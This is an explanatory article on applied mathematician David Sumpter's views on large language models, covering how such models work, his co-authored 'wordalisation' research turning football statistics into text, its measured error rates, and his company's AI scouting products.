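# David Sumpter on ChatGPT and large language models

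## Who is David Sumpter, and what background do his views on language models need?

David Sumpter is a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University in Sweden, a writer of popular books on mathematics and a co-founder of Twelve Football, a company that sells data analysis to football clubs. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he has spoken and published on large language models. Developers train these programs on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and usually train them further to follow instructions. Sumpter's background is in modelling animals, crowds and football teams, and he also builds products that use other companies' language models.

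### From bee colonies to football

Sumpter's doctoral work in Manchester was on how bee colonies organise themselves, according to Uppsala University's profile *David Sumpter creates structure in apparent randomness*, which also credits him with formulas for housing segregation and for the spread of depression among young people. He also spent ten years on the mathematics of fish. In an interview, Training Ground Guru's *David Sumpter* (2023), he said the central idea is that fish move in their tens of thousands, yet each one attends to only two or three neighbours, which is enough for the whole shoal to turn together. To model this kind of behaviour, researchers give every individual a short rule, simulate the group and compare its movement with that of real animals.

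Sumpter applied the approach to football in *Soccermatics* (2016). The book uses Voronoi diagrams, which assign each point on the pitch to the nearest player, and a simple "expected goals" model, a formula for the chance that a shot goes in. In *Automated Explanation of Machine Learning Models of Footballing Actions in Words*, Rahimian, Flisar and Sumpter (2025) point out that coaches already talk about the model's two inputs, the distance to goal and how much of the goal the shooter can see. After the book came out, Sumpter worked half-time for two years at Hammarby, a Stockholm club, where he joined the staff at training and wrote about the team's data for its website.

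His work with the Dutch club Ajax shows this habit of mind most clearly. Google researchers had used an advanced AI system to predict how players move, and Sumpter's group wanted to know whether methods that had succeeded at chess would also solve football. He told Training Ground Guru that they would not. For most of a match, a very simple model can describe a footballer's movement using the team's average position and the position of the ball. He presented this model only as a baseline, and said that a player who regularly departs from it may have a special role and deserves attention. That limit matters because a model that fits most movement can still miss the few runs that decide a game.

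Sumpter then wrote three more popular books. *Outnumbered* (2018) examines the algorithms behind search engines, social media and political targeting. *The Ten Equations that Rule the World* (2020) became an international bestseller, according to Penguin Random House's *David Sumpter*. *Four Ways of Thinking* (2023) sorts reasoning into statistical, interactive, chaotic and complex types.

### Twelve Football and his commercial interest

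Twelve Football describes Earpiece, an AI scouting assistant, as its core product. A scout or coach sends a WhatsApp message such as "Tell me about Jude Bellingham" and gets a written report on the player, according to The Star's *How AI and WhatsApp are helping football clubs* (2025). Sumpter therefore has a financial stake in one of the uses of language models that he recommends. He said that Earpiece "is democratising access to football data" in Training Ground Guru's *Members to have free access to AI Scouting Assistant* (2025), a joint announcement by the site and Twelve promoting a £25-a-month membership.

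In the 2023 interview, before Earpiece, he said that a place in the academic world let him be "reasonably honest" about the AI products that vendors bring to clubs, since he was not so much part of the industry. He has a point, since a professor doesn't rely on sales for a living. But in the same conversation he described Twelve's work for a big Premier League club and for another club in Spain. The research papers also have ties to both Uppsala and Twelve. Rahimian and colleagues list him under both. *Representing data in words* (Caut, Rouillard and colleagues, 2025) lists him under Uppsala alone and another author, Ágúst Pálmason, under Twelve. Outsiders can check the methods published in the papers, so the papers deserve more weight than the announcements.

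The company Twelve used to ask clubs to describe in words five or six things that mattered to them, and then turned each into a number and a chart. Sumpter's later research with language models does the reverse, turning numbers into words.

### What he argued before ChatGPT

Sumpter's views in this part date from 2018 and concern an earlier generation of software, so they are not opinions of ChatGPT.

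In *Outnumbered*, Sumpter (2018) asked, among other things, whether Google's algorithms are racist and sexist and why election forecasts fail. His general answer was that the public had mistaken sales pitches for reality. Clegg (2018), in a review of the book, reports that Sumpter often built his own model of an algorithm to find out how well it worked, and often found the algorithm feeble. The book also tries to place the AI of the day on a scale of animal intelligence. Sumpter rules out humans, then dogs, then bees, and ends with the bacterium, in a chapter titled "The bacterial brain".

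He set out the comparison that November in an Uppsala University interview, *Algorithms have a level of intelligence just below that of a bacterium* (2018). An *E. coli* bacterium in the gut knows what food to look for, he said, and algorithms are not even at that level. He placed bees far higher. British researchers had trained a bumblebee to push a ball into a goal by rewarding it with food, and a second bee learned the trick by watching the first. Sumpter was ranking intelligence by what an organism does for itself in its surroundings, such as finding food or learning from others of its kind. A program that performs one task superbly still scores close to zero on that scale. The scale is a reasonable corrective to talk of thinking machines, but it is a poor guide to how useful or disruptive such a program might be.

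Sumpter also said in the interview that people overestimate how accurate algorithms are, and that studies found humans and algorithms about equally reliable at assessing the future. He described a student's project on language-processing software, which completed the comparison "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" with "housewife". Software of this type typically represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to occur nearby. It completes the comparison by doing arithmetic on those lists, so it reproduces whatever associations the texts it learned from contain. Sumpter concluded that algorithms pick up human prejudice from human writing and carry it further. This applies to today's models too, since they also learn from human writing.

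Two months earlier, in September 2018, he had lectured at a symposium that Uppsala University held with the Tokyo Institute of Technology. The university's news item on the event, *Will AI take over the world?*, is mostly about fake news. Sumpter described an experiment in which researchers showed people false news stories and asked which ones they remembered. Some of the stories had circulated during the US presidential campaign, and the researchers had made up the others for the experiment. Participants claimed to remember both kinds at the same rate.

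The invented stories work like a placebo in a drug trial. They show how often people claim to remember something they never saw. If people claim to remember the real stories no more often, there is no sign that they remembered those stories at all. Sumpter concluded that fake news does not strongly affect people's perception of reality, but the experiment cannot establish that. A headline may shift someone's opinion and then be forgotten, and an average over all participants can hide a small group that reads and believes a lot of fake news. Sumpter allowed for such groups in the November interview, where he said that, according to American studies, 1 to 5 per cent of the population live in conspiracy bubbles.

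When asked after the lecture whether AI would take over the world, Sumpter said he did not think so. He said the methods were "quite the same as when I was a student" and found it hard to believe they would change in the foreseeable future. In November he was a little more guarded, saying he was sceptical of a takeover "at least within the next century". Raazesh Sainudiin, who organized the workshop, answered the same question by saying that AI methods learn from past data, so using them for economic ends can entrench the status quo and harm society even if no machine seizes power.

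Most of the century covered by Sumpter's prediction about a takeover is still ahead, but the reason he gave for it now looks weaker. He was right that fitting a neural network to data is an old technique, but within about four years, new designs and far more text and computing power changed what it could produce. By 2025 he was a co-author of Caut and colleagues' paper, which credits language models with "impressive mathematical and reasoning capabilities".

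### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or a few digits. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that marks the end.

The probability of a whole passage is then the product of the probabilities at each step. For tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$,

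$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Take the three words "Fish swim together", with each word as one token. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Next token | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Fish | 0.02 |
| Fish | swim | 0.30 |
| Fish swim | together | 0.10 |

The whole passage has probability 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0006. At the third step, "in" might have had a probability of 0.40, and a program that always chose the most likely token would have written "Fish swim in". Most chatbots choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, often with some adjustment, so the same question can produce different answers. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, compares this way of generating text to the autoregressive models used in economics, which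 forecast the next value of a series from its earlier values.

A language model calculates its probabilities with a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. One could in principle use a table of how often each word follows each sequence of words, but *Machines of Meaning* (2024) notes that large vocabularies make such a table unmanageable even for short sequences. With 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible sequences of three. During training, the network predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program then adjusts the values slightly so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of that probability. If "together" was the true next word, raising its probability from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the error from about 2.3 to 1.6. Through many small corrections over enormous amounts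 of text, the network learns grammar, facts and styles of argument, because all of them help with prediction.

This description covers the training task but not what happens inside the finished network. *Against LLM reductionism* argues that next-token training profoundly shapes a model's output but does not tell us how the model works internally or which abilities the training can produce. "It only predicts the next word" accurately describes how the system produces output, but it is a poor guide to the system's limits.

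Later training turned text predictors into assistants. A model trained only to predict text may continue a question with more questions, since many texts do. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. This stage may also affect word choice. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts probably comes from language models. Their comparison of models was consistent with human feedback contributing to this, but their experiment with human participants was less clear. From 2024 developers also used reinforcement learning to make models work through problems in steps. The model writes out its working on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming,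 and training strengthens the patterns that lead to correct results. The working consists of ordinary tokens, so each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It can include instructions, background information and data. Applications often begin it with a system prompt, which tells the model what role to take, and many add a few worked examples for the model to imitate, which is called few-shot prompting. Prompting changes the text on which the model's probabilities depend without changing the network, and it costs far less than further training.

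A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in the data it was given. The Get Goalside newsletter article *Understand football and you'll understand AI* traces hallucinations to next-word prediction, which produces some obvious errors and, more worryingly, some that are hard to notice. Out-of-date training data causes related errors. Ryan Beal, who runs a sports analytics company, told the newsletter that the model behind ChatGPT still had the striker Harry Kane at Tottenham several months after his move to Bayern Munich. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches current facts from a database and puts them in the prompt. Language models also often struggle to present numerical data, partly because they handle numbers as text tokens and not as quantities, according to Caut and colleagues.

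### His statements and papers since 2022

Sumpter's public record on language models is small, and most of it concerns football. The two research papers speak for all their authors.

- **3 February 2023.** In the Training Ground Guru interview he recalls a football chatbot that he and his colleagues wrote a few years earlier, and expects such applications to become more common. His complaints about AI hype there concern other products, above all software that claims to predict injuries.
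- **26 October 2023.** Training Ground Guru's *On-demand* (2023) advertises his masterclass on ChatGPT for football scouts, which covers how to phrase queries and what to believe in the answers. He also demonstrates ScoutGPT, a Twelve product.
- **21 July 2024.** Get Goalside publishes his remarks on machine learning as curve fitting and on language models as a means of communicating about other models.
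- **March 2025.** Caut and colleagues, six authors including Sumpter, introduce "wordalisation", a method for turning data into readable text.
- **April 2025.** Rahimian, Flisar and Sumpter apply the method to shots at goal.
- **5 June 2025.** He promotes Earpiece in the joint announcement by Training Ground Guru and Twelve.
- **7 May 2026.** Sumpter (2026), in *David Sumpter on football analytics and artificial intelligence*, presents case studies from clubs to the FIFA Training Centre. The accompanying summary describes AI as an aid to qualified scouts and not a replacement for them.
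- **Undated.** EuroCC's *New HPC podcast episode* announces a conversation with him about mathematics, football clubs and Earpiece.

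## How does Sumpter explain language models, and which claims about them does he dispute?

Sumpter told the newsletter Get Goalside in July 2024 that machine learning is "mostly statistics and fitting curves to data". He was describing machine learning as a whole, meaning methods in which a program adjusts itself to examples. These methods include language models, but he did not single them out, and the newsletter's explanations of next-word prediction come from other people.

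The newsletter illustrates curve fitting with the line of best fit taught at school. One way to find it is to draw a line through a scatter of points, add up how far each point lies from it, then try another line and keep whichever has the smaller total. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, while a large language model has billions. Training the model also means adjusting its numbers to reduce the error.

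A model fitted to data misses whatever nobody recorded. Sumpter told the newsletter that "lots of things we observe in football are not in the data", and that an analyst who works only from data starts by throwing away everything people know about the game. But he thinks the gap can be narrowed. In his interview for Training Ground Guru's *Curiosity-based approach to analytics* (February 2023), he recalled the former England defender Gary Neville saying that nobody can measure the look on players' faces when they go a goal down. Sumpter agreed about the faces, but he measured whether each player performed better or worse after the goal.

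Sumpter told Get Goalside that "we don't use them to model the world", referring to language models. He and his colleagues at Twelve Football build ordinary statistical models and use a language model to communicate the results. He compared the text it produces to a shot map, a chart of where a team's shots came from, which gives a reasonable picture of the data but not the only true one. His remark describes how Twelve uses language models, not the limits of what they can do. The comparison is also slightly too generous, because plotting software puts each shot where the data place it and draws the same map every time, whereas a language model picks its words by probability and can add a claim that the data do not support.

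### The parrot that the authors later removed

The firmest statement carrying Sumpter's name on whether language models understand is in the first version of *Representing data in words*, which Caut, Sumpter and four colleagues submitted on 27 January 2025. They accepted the "stochastic parrots" view, named after a phrase that Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced in 2021. On this view, a language model predicts the next phrase in a sequence "without understanding or reasoning". Caut and colleagues rejected "more speculative ideas about the general intelligence of these models", and described their own method as forcing the parrot to write texts that reflect their model of the data. Nothing shows which of the six wrote the passage.

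They explain prompting similarly. A good prompt is one that makes the user's desired answer a likely continuation of the text. If a user types "I missed the bus today" and adds "I felt so …", the next word will probably name an emotion. If the user types "1+4=5; 7+12=19; 3+13=…", the likely continuation is the sum.

The authors also asked ChatGPT for a poem about the footballer Lionel Messi's greatness in numbers. It wrote that he had scored 474 goals "in Spain", but that is his total in the Spanish league, and he scored more in Spain overall. A human poet might take the same liberty to keep the metre, so the error is poor evidence about whether ChatGPT understands what it writes. It does show why a scout would want to check such a text against the data.

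A later revision of the paper drops the parrot metaphor. In the opening, Caut and colleagues now credit language models with "impressive mathematical and reasoning capabilities", a phrase missing from the first version. They also now write of forcing the pre-trained model, rather than the parrot, to produce their texts. They give no reason for the change, and may have changed their minds or simply wanted a more neutral tone. The two versions contradict each other on whether models can reason, unless they use the word in different senses, so anyone who cites Sumpter on this question needs to say which version they mean.

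The authors express distrust of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, in both the first version and the revision. The first version cites research showing that small changes to a test's wording can drastically alter the results, and agrees with two researchers that benchmarking of language understanding "is broken". The authors dispute that a high score shows how well a model will do a particular job. They have a good case for their own job, since no standard test covers how people talk about football, but the case is weaker for tasks with an answer that anyone can check.

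### Why numbers are awkward for a text predictor

The revised paper praises language models' reasoning but then criticizes them for treating numbers as text. Harry Kane's score for aerial duels, taken from the paper, illustrates the difficulty. His z-score was −0.487, meaning he was 0.487 standard deviations below the average forward. Under the paper's rules, a score between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as "average" and one between −1.0 and −0.5 as "below average", so labelling Kane requires determining which side of −0.5 his score falls on.

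A spreadsheet stores both values as quantities and compares them in one operation. A language model might receive them like this, although the exact split varies from model to model:

| Number | Possible tokens |
|---|---|
| −0.487 | "−", "0", ".", "487" |
| −0.5 | "−", "0", ".", "5" |

The two sequences differ only in the last token, and 487 is a larger whole number than 5. A model that compared them as whole numbers would place Kane further below zero than the threshold and label him "below average". To get the right answer, the model must have learned that digits after a decimal point stand for tenths, hundredths and thousandths, which makes 0.487 smaller than 0.5, and that a minus sign reverses the order. Kane is therefore just above the threshold, and the correct label is "average".

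A network could learn these rules, and a model can also write out the comparison in steps or pass it to a calculator. Reading numbers as tokens makes errors more likely but not inevitable. The authors avoid the risk by having ordinary code make the comparison, so the language model receives the word "average" instead of having to interpret the number.

### Hype and the 2023 lectures

Sumpter's harshest criticism of AI is of products for football clubs. In the February 2023 interview, he told Training Ground Guru that there would never be a computerised manager and called the idea "the AI bullshit part of it". He was also annoyed by companies that offered to predict injuries at Hammarby from questionnaires and other data on its 22 players.

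He made two arguments against the injury software. The first was that 22 players are far too few to support such predictions, since the companies could not use data from anyone else's players. The second was that, by common sense, software is unlikely to be able to tell whether the midfielder Kevin De Bruyne will get injured next week. The first argument is much better, because the records of 22 players contain only so much information, however good the software is. Common sense is a less reliable guide to AI. In early 2023, few people would have thought it likely that a chatbot would soon be solving open problems in mathematics.

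By May 2026, Sumpter was making a large claim of his own, telling the FIFA Training Centre that "With AI, anyone can find a Florian Wirtz," referring to the German international. FIFA's page for the talk includes a note that AI forecasts do not always come true and that researchers need to do more to validate such models for football. That caution is closer to what Sumpter said about vendors in 2023.

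Sumpter had an obvious opportunity to discuss ChatGPT in September 2023, when he gave public lectures on consecutive days in Oxford and at the London School of Economics. Both drew on his new book, *Four Ways of Thinking*. The Oxford announcement, Oxford Mathematics' *Four Ways of Thinking* (2023), advertises examples from signing footballers to bickering less with a partner, and mentions AI only in a list of his research interests. The LSE's description of Sumpter's *Four ways of thinking* (2023) is about everyday decisions. A viewer's timed outline of the Oxford recording, Sumpter's *Four Ways of Thinking* (2023), runs from the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment to chaos and complexity. It has no entry for AI, although it would not show a passing remark.

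Sumpter's known statements since 2022 do not address whether AI threatens human survival.

### Does curve fitting rule out understanding?

Sceptics often move from the way developers build language models to a conclusion about what the models lack. Sumpter has not made this argument in his known statements, but his curve-fitting remark invites it. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Developers make language models by fitting them to data.
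2. Fitting captures patterns in the data.
3. Therefore, language models do not understand what they write.

The premises are broadly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them. "Patterns" might mean which words tend to appear together, or the rule that produced the data. The conclusion requires the further assumption that fitting a model to the data never recovers that rule.

Addition is a simple counterexample. Suppose someone wants a formula that takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and chooses the form

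$$f(a,b)=w_1a+w_2b+c,$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ are adjustable. Fitting it to the sums 1+4=5, 7+12=19 and 3+13=16 gives three equations:

$$w_1+4w_2+c=5,\qquad 7w_1+12w_2+c=19,\qquad 3w_1+13w_2+c=16.$$

The only solution is $w_1=1$, $w_2=1$ and $c=0$, so the fitted formula is $a+b$. It returns 641 for 250 and 391, a pair not used in the fitting. A table that stores the three sums also fits the data with zero error, but it has no entry for a fourth pair. One can tell the formula from the table only by trying new pairs or examining how each produces its answers.

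This example is an easy case because a formula with three adjustable numbers can do little except add. A network with billions of adjustable numbers has ample capacity to memorise instead, so it takes testing to find out whether it has found a rule. The answer may differ from one subject to another.

Sumpter's own field offers a related reason for caution. The outline of his Oxford lecture includes the entry "Simple rules create complex patterns in simulations", and the fish he studies turn together as a shoal although each follows only a few neighbours. Similarly, a simple training rule may produce a network that does something complicated. Sumpter has not drawn this parallel himself.

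The first premise also needs updating, because developers now reward correct answers as well as fitting models to existing text. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. A program checks every step, and training strengthens whatever led to a valid proof. SciLogs' *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away* describes a proposal by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton to go much further. They want AI systems to generate their own data by acting in an environment, and to be rewarded based on what happens there.

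A model that learns only to imitate text will pick up a common mistake if enough people have written it down. If a checker determines the reward, the model gets no reward for repeating that mistake. This training can still be called curve fitting, but the model is no longer being fitted only to produce likely text.

All this defeats the argument without proving its conclusion false. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, surveyed the dispute over whether the models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, "in any humanlike sense". A correct answer will not persuade someone who thinks such understanding requires a body or conscious experience. Mitchell also suggested, in a 2025 book review, that the question may be badly put. Nobody says that a library understands its books, and "understanding" may be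 an equally poor word for a language model. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a library cannot supply a proof that nobody has written.

### What the 2026 mathematics results refute

Sumpter's FIFA talk dates from 7 May 2026. About a week later, according to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it started to become clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. There had been signs of this earlier in the year, when a 23-year-old without formal mathematical training made headlines by claiming that he had used ChatGPT to solve one of the Erdős problems, according to Tangermann's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI*. These problems are conjectures left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

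OpenAI later announced a new result on non-sofic groups. In mathematics, a group is a system of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a Rubik's cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. For more than 20 years, mathematicians had been unable to find a group that was not sofic. By November, Saunders (2026) was arguing in *AI has solved a host of big maths problems* that such successes threatened the whole field.

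These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what they have read, because nobody had published the solutions. They also refute the claim that the models cannot reason, if reasoning means reaching a new conclusion by valid steps. This counts against the view that Sumpter and his co-authors accepted in January 2025. Their doubts about benchmarks do not weaken this evidence, because the wording of a prompt can change a test score but does not affect whether a given proof is valid.

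Several other sceptical claims still stand. Developers still train the models by adjusting numbers to reduce an error or raise a reward, so "fitting curves" remains a fair description of the training. A model that proves a theorem can still get a figure wrong in a scouting report, where no proof checker will catch the mistake. The injury records of 22 players still provide little data. A valid proof does not show whether the system that wrote it understands mathematics as humans do.

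How much credit the AI deserves is also debatable. *AI versus mathematicians?*, a Plus Maths podcast with the Cambridge mathematician Henry Bradford, discusses this question for the result on non-sofic groups, which is in his field. The AI may well have taken much of what it used from earlier human work. That would weaken the claim that it did everything alone, but it would not mean the AI was parroting, since mathematicians also build on one another's work.

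Mathematicians' public warnings changed over the same months. The declaration that Tangermann reported, published by mid-June, cited the technology industry's "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency" (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). The two warnings are compatible, because companies have a motive to exaggerate even when the abilities are real. Sumpter's advice that clubs should check what a vendor's product can do is as useful for a strong product as for a weak one.

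## What has Sumpter built with language models, and how accurate is it?

Sumpter and his co-authors have a method for turning data into readable text. They named it wordalisation, by analogy with visualisation, which turns numbers into a chart. Ordinary code calculates the statistics and classifies the results as good or bad. A language model then rewrites the code's output in livelier prose. Caut and colleagues tried the method on footballers, personality tests and an international survey of values.

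### From a number to a word

The code starts by comparing a player with others in the same position. For each metric, such as goals per 90 minutes, it calculates a z-score,

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the player's value, $\mu$ is the average for the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's values are spread. Suppose forwards average 0.30 goals per 90 minutes with a standard deviation of 0.15 (invented figures). A forward who scores 0.60 then has a z-score of (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.15 = 2. Z-scores put goals, passes and duels on one scale.

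The code then looks up a word for each score. The table shows the paper's thresholds for footballers, along with the share of players who would get each word if the scores followed a bell curve.

| Z-score | Word | Share on a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | outstanding | 7% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | excellent | 9% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | good | 15% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | average | 38% |
| −1.0 to −0.5 | below average | 15% |
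| Below −1.0 | poor | 16% |

Caut and colleagues call these rules a normative model because they express a judgement about what the numbers mean. A player must be 1.5 standard deviations above average to be "outstanding" but only 1 below to be "poor". If the statistics followed a bell curve, more than twice as many players would be poor as outstanding. Real football statistics are often lopsided, so the true shares will differ.

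The thresholds also change with the subject. In the survey application, a country within one standard deviation of the mean counts as average on neutrality, one of the survey's social factors. A forward with a score of 0.8 is therefore described as "good", while a country with the same score is "averagely neutral". Both thresholds are defensible, but someone who reads only the finished text cannot tell what they are.

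Finally, the code puts the words into a template, with one sentence per metric. The result is accurate but, as the authors admit, bland.

### The four-part prompt

The language model receives this template text as part of a prompt with four components:

1. **Who it is.** The system prompt tells the model that it is a UK-based football scout who gives succinct explanations.
2. **What it knows.** A series of questions and answers supplies background knowledge. One answer explains that goals matter most for a forward, but that a scout should also check expected goals in case the player has just been lucky. A football expert described the statistics for this application, while the personality application uses descriptions from Wikipedia.
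3. **What data to use.** This is the template text, with words in place of most of the numbers.
4. **How to answer.** The instructions ask for four sentences, covering an overview, the player's strengths, the areas where he is average or weak, and a comparison with others in his position. A few worked examples follow, which the authors found essential to the quality of the output.

The paper's main example is Harry Kane. These are four of his scores, each with the label the code chose and the description the language model then wrote.

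| Metric | Z-score | Label from the code | Description in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected goals, without penalties | 2.101 | outstanding | outstanding |
| Goals | 2.041 | outstanding | outstanding |
| Assists | −0.717 | below average | below average |
| Key passes | −0.474 | average | below average |

The last row contains a mistake. The code labelled Kane "average" for key passes, which are passes that set up a shot, but the language model wrote that he creates few chances for teammates, "as evidenced by his below-average assist and key pass numbers". His score is in fact slightly below the mean, but the model received only the word "average". The instructions may have contributed to the error, because a single sentence in them covers both average and weak areas.

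The model also wrote that Kane had "clinical finishing ability". His figures show that he scores a lot and gets good chances. But a clinical finisher scores more often than his chances would predict, and the description doesn't compare his goals with his chances. This error is harder to notice than the one about key passes because it sounds like something a scout would say.

### How often the texts go wrong

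In the revised paper, Caut and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write texts under three conditions, then asked the same model whether each text contained implications or conclusions that the statistical description did not support.

| What the model received | Texts with unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| No data on the subject | 91% |
| Raw statistics | 50% |
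| The full wordalisation prompt | 18% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The 91 per cent figure is a baseline. The authors told the model to answer even without data, so the figure does not show how often it would invent facts without that instruction. The comparison between 50 and 18 per cent matters more, and it supports their case for giving a language model words instead of numbers. But the paper describes the middle condition as sending only the raw statistics, so the background answers and worked examples may explain some of the improvement.

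Nearly one text in five (18 per cent) still contains errors. The template text is accurate, so the language model presumably introduces most of them when it rewrites that text. A club that cared only about accuracy would do better to read the template text, although it is duller.

Using one model as both writer and judge makes the percentages less reliable. A model that treats every high scorer as a clinical finisher may write that claim and then mark it as correct. It may also flag a harmless phrase, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 18 per cent. The ranking of the three conditions is more reliable than the exact figures, since the same judge marked them all. The figures also apply to only one model, and a newer one might handle raw statistics much better, which would reduce the advantage of wordalisation.

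The authors also tested whether a language model could work out the original label for each metric from the finished text, without seeing the data. From the sentence about Kane's outstanding goal numbers, for example, it should choose "outstanding" for goals. Random guessing would be right one time in six for footballers, where there are six possible labels, one in five for countries and one in two for personality traits.

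The model recovered the labels well for countries and personality tests, but less well for footballers. Caut and colleagues attributed this to the more varied writing in the football texts. One text said that the forward W. Bony had "struggled to make a significant impact in the attacking phase of play". That sentence summarises several metrics at once, so no one could recover the label for each metric from it. A low score can therefore mean that a text leaves out detail rather than that it is false. In the first version of the paper, Caut and colleagues also wrote that the football texts, on inspection, contained no inaccuracies, which is hard to accept given the Kane example and the later 18 per cent figure.

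When the model was not given the data, the recovered labels were still more accurate than guessing for footballers and countries, but not for the anonymous people who had taken the personality test. The model's training text probably included information about the players and countries. A correct sentence about a famous forward may therefore come from that training and not from the data. This is a problem for scouts, who are often looking for players few people have written about, or for a recent change in someone's form.

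For the revised paper, the authors also used human judges. From both kinds of evaluation, they conclude that wordalisation produces engaging texts that accurately represent the data. In the first version they were more cautious about automated tests, saying that these cover one narrow aspect of performance and cannot replace using the application and judging whether it helps.

### Putting a shot into words

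The Kane text describes a player's statistics. Rahimian and colleagues, including Sumpter, extended the method to explain a statistical model's estimate of the chance that a shot becomes a goal. They fitted a separate expected-goals model to each of six competitions, using factors such as the distance to goal, the goalkeeper's position and the number of opponents in the triangle between the ball and the two posts.

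The model is a logistic regression. It adds up the effects of the variables to get the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the chance of scoring divided by the chance of not scoring, and then converts the total into a probability:

$$\text{log-odds}=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j,\qquad P(\text{goal})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{log-odds}}}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of a variable for the shot and $\beta_j$ is its weight in the model. To explain a shot, the authors calculate how much each variable moved the log-odds compared with an average shot, which is $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the variable's average value.

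Suppose each opponent in the triangle has a weight of −0.5 and the average shot has two opponents there (again, invented figures). Four opponents then add −0.5 × (4 − 2) = −1 to a shot's log-odds. If the log-odds were otherwise −2, they fall to −3, and the chance of scoring drops from about 12 to 5 per cent. In the match between Germany and Scotland at Euro 2024, a shot with four opponents in the triangle had a 3 per cent chance of scoring, in large part because of this crowding.

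Code turns the contributions into sentences and leaves out any between −0.1 and 0.1, a cut-off the authors call somewhat arbitrary. It also labels the chance of scoring by comparing it with other shots, so anything from about 10 to 30 per cent is a "high-quality chance". That suits football, where most shots miss, but it could mislead an outsider. In the paper's example, a goal by Florian Wirtz, the template describes a 14 per cent chance as "a good probability of scoring", although a player would miss such a shot about six times in seven.

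The template text for Wirtz's goal has worse problems. It says one opponent was within three metres of him, then describes the nearest opponent as far away. It also says the chance was better because many players were blocking his path. The calculation behind this may be sound, since the contribution is positive when fewer opponents than usual are in the way, but the code attached the wrong explanation. These errors came from the ordinary code that wordalisation relies on to get the facts right, before any language model had processed the text.

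A human-written commentary on the same goal serves as an example for the language model to imitate. Its writer corrected the reasoning, saying Wirtz scored *despite* the opponents in front of him, but changed the chance from 14 to 15 per cent. An example like this may teach the model to depart from its data.

To test the results, Rahimian and colleagues asked a language model to rate how engaging each text was. They also asked it whether a given variable had raised the chance of a goal, lowered it or made no difference, and compared the answers with the actual contributions. They reported accuracy for only two variables, both about where the player took the shot. A plain list of the contributions was the most accurate but not very engaging. The full method came second for accuracy and first for engagement.

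The authors call this the best balance, which is reasonable for television commentary but less so for a coach deciding what to practise. A test of two variables cannot support their claim that the texts are "factually correct". They had not yet asked coaches whether the descriptions were accurate or useful, and said this was the next step.

### From research to products

Sumpter was teaching scouts to use language models before either paper appeared. His 2023 masterclass for Training Ground Guru covered how to summarise statistics with ChatGPT and how to build chatbots into scouting work with the programming language Python. He also demonstrated ScoutGPT there. According to the site's notice, it could write a report with charts and text on almost any player in the world.

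Sumpter told The Athletic that Earpiece runs on WhatsApp because most people in football are at the training ground or the stadium, not at a laptop, according to nss sports' *How WhatsApp could revolutionize football*. The Star reported that the service covers about 300 men's and women's competitions and can produce shortlists as well as reports. A recruiter might ask for the best midfielders under 21 in the Premier League. Access starts at €25 a month, while personalised projects with Twelve can cost €9,000 a year, according to *AI in Sports is Inevitable* (2026). That is far cheaper than employing an analyst, so Sumpter's claim that Earpiece widens access to data is plausible, though the price doesn't show how good the advice is.

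Some of that advice goes beyond what the papers tested. In the joint announcement by Training Ground Guru and Twelve, a user asks whether Leo Walta, a midfielder at the Swedish club Sirius, could step up to the Dutch league, and Earpiece's answer is "cautiously optimistic". Caut and colleagues checked whether a text matched its data, but not whether forecasts like this one were accurate. Testing that would require recording Earpiece's predictions before transfers and comparing them with what happened.

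The claim by nss sports that WhatsApp's encryption gives clubs total confidentiality is also too strong. Encryption hides a message from outsiders in transit, but Twelve's software has to read the question to answer it. A club that asks about a transfer target therefore reveals its interest to a supplier that may also serve its rivals.

In April 2025, Twelve put a similar system on Swedish television as Aida, an AI analyst whose avatar appeared alongside the human experts. In *Could an AI pundit join Neville and Carragher in the Sky studio?* (Westbrook, 2025), Ida Höglund Persson of Twelve explains that the company first puts the statistics into "boring text" and then tells a language model to make that text engaging. The papers divide the work in the same way. Many viewers hated Aida, but Persson complained that nobody had really listened to the analysis, so the reaction reflects how people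 feel about artificial presenters more than the quality of the text.

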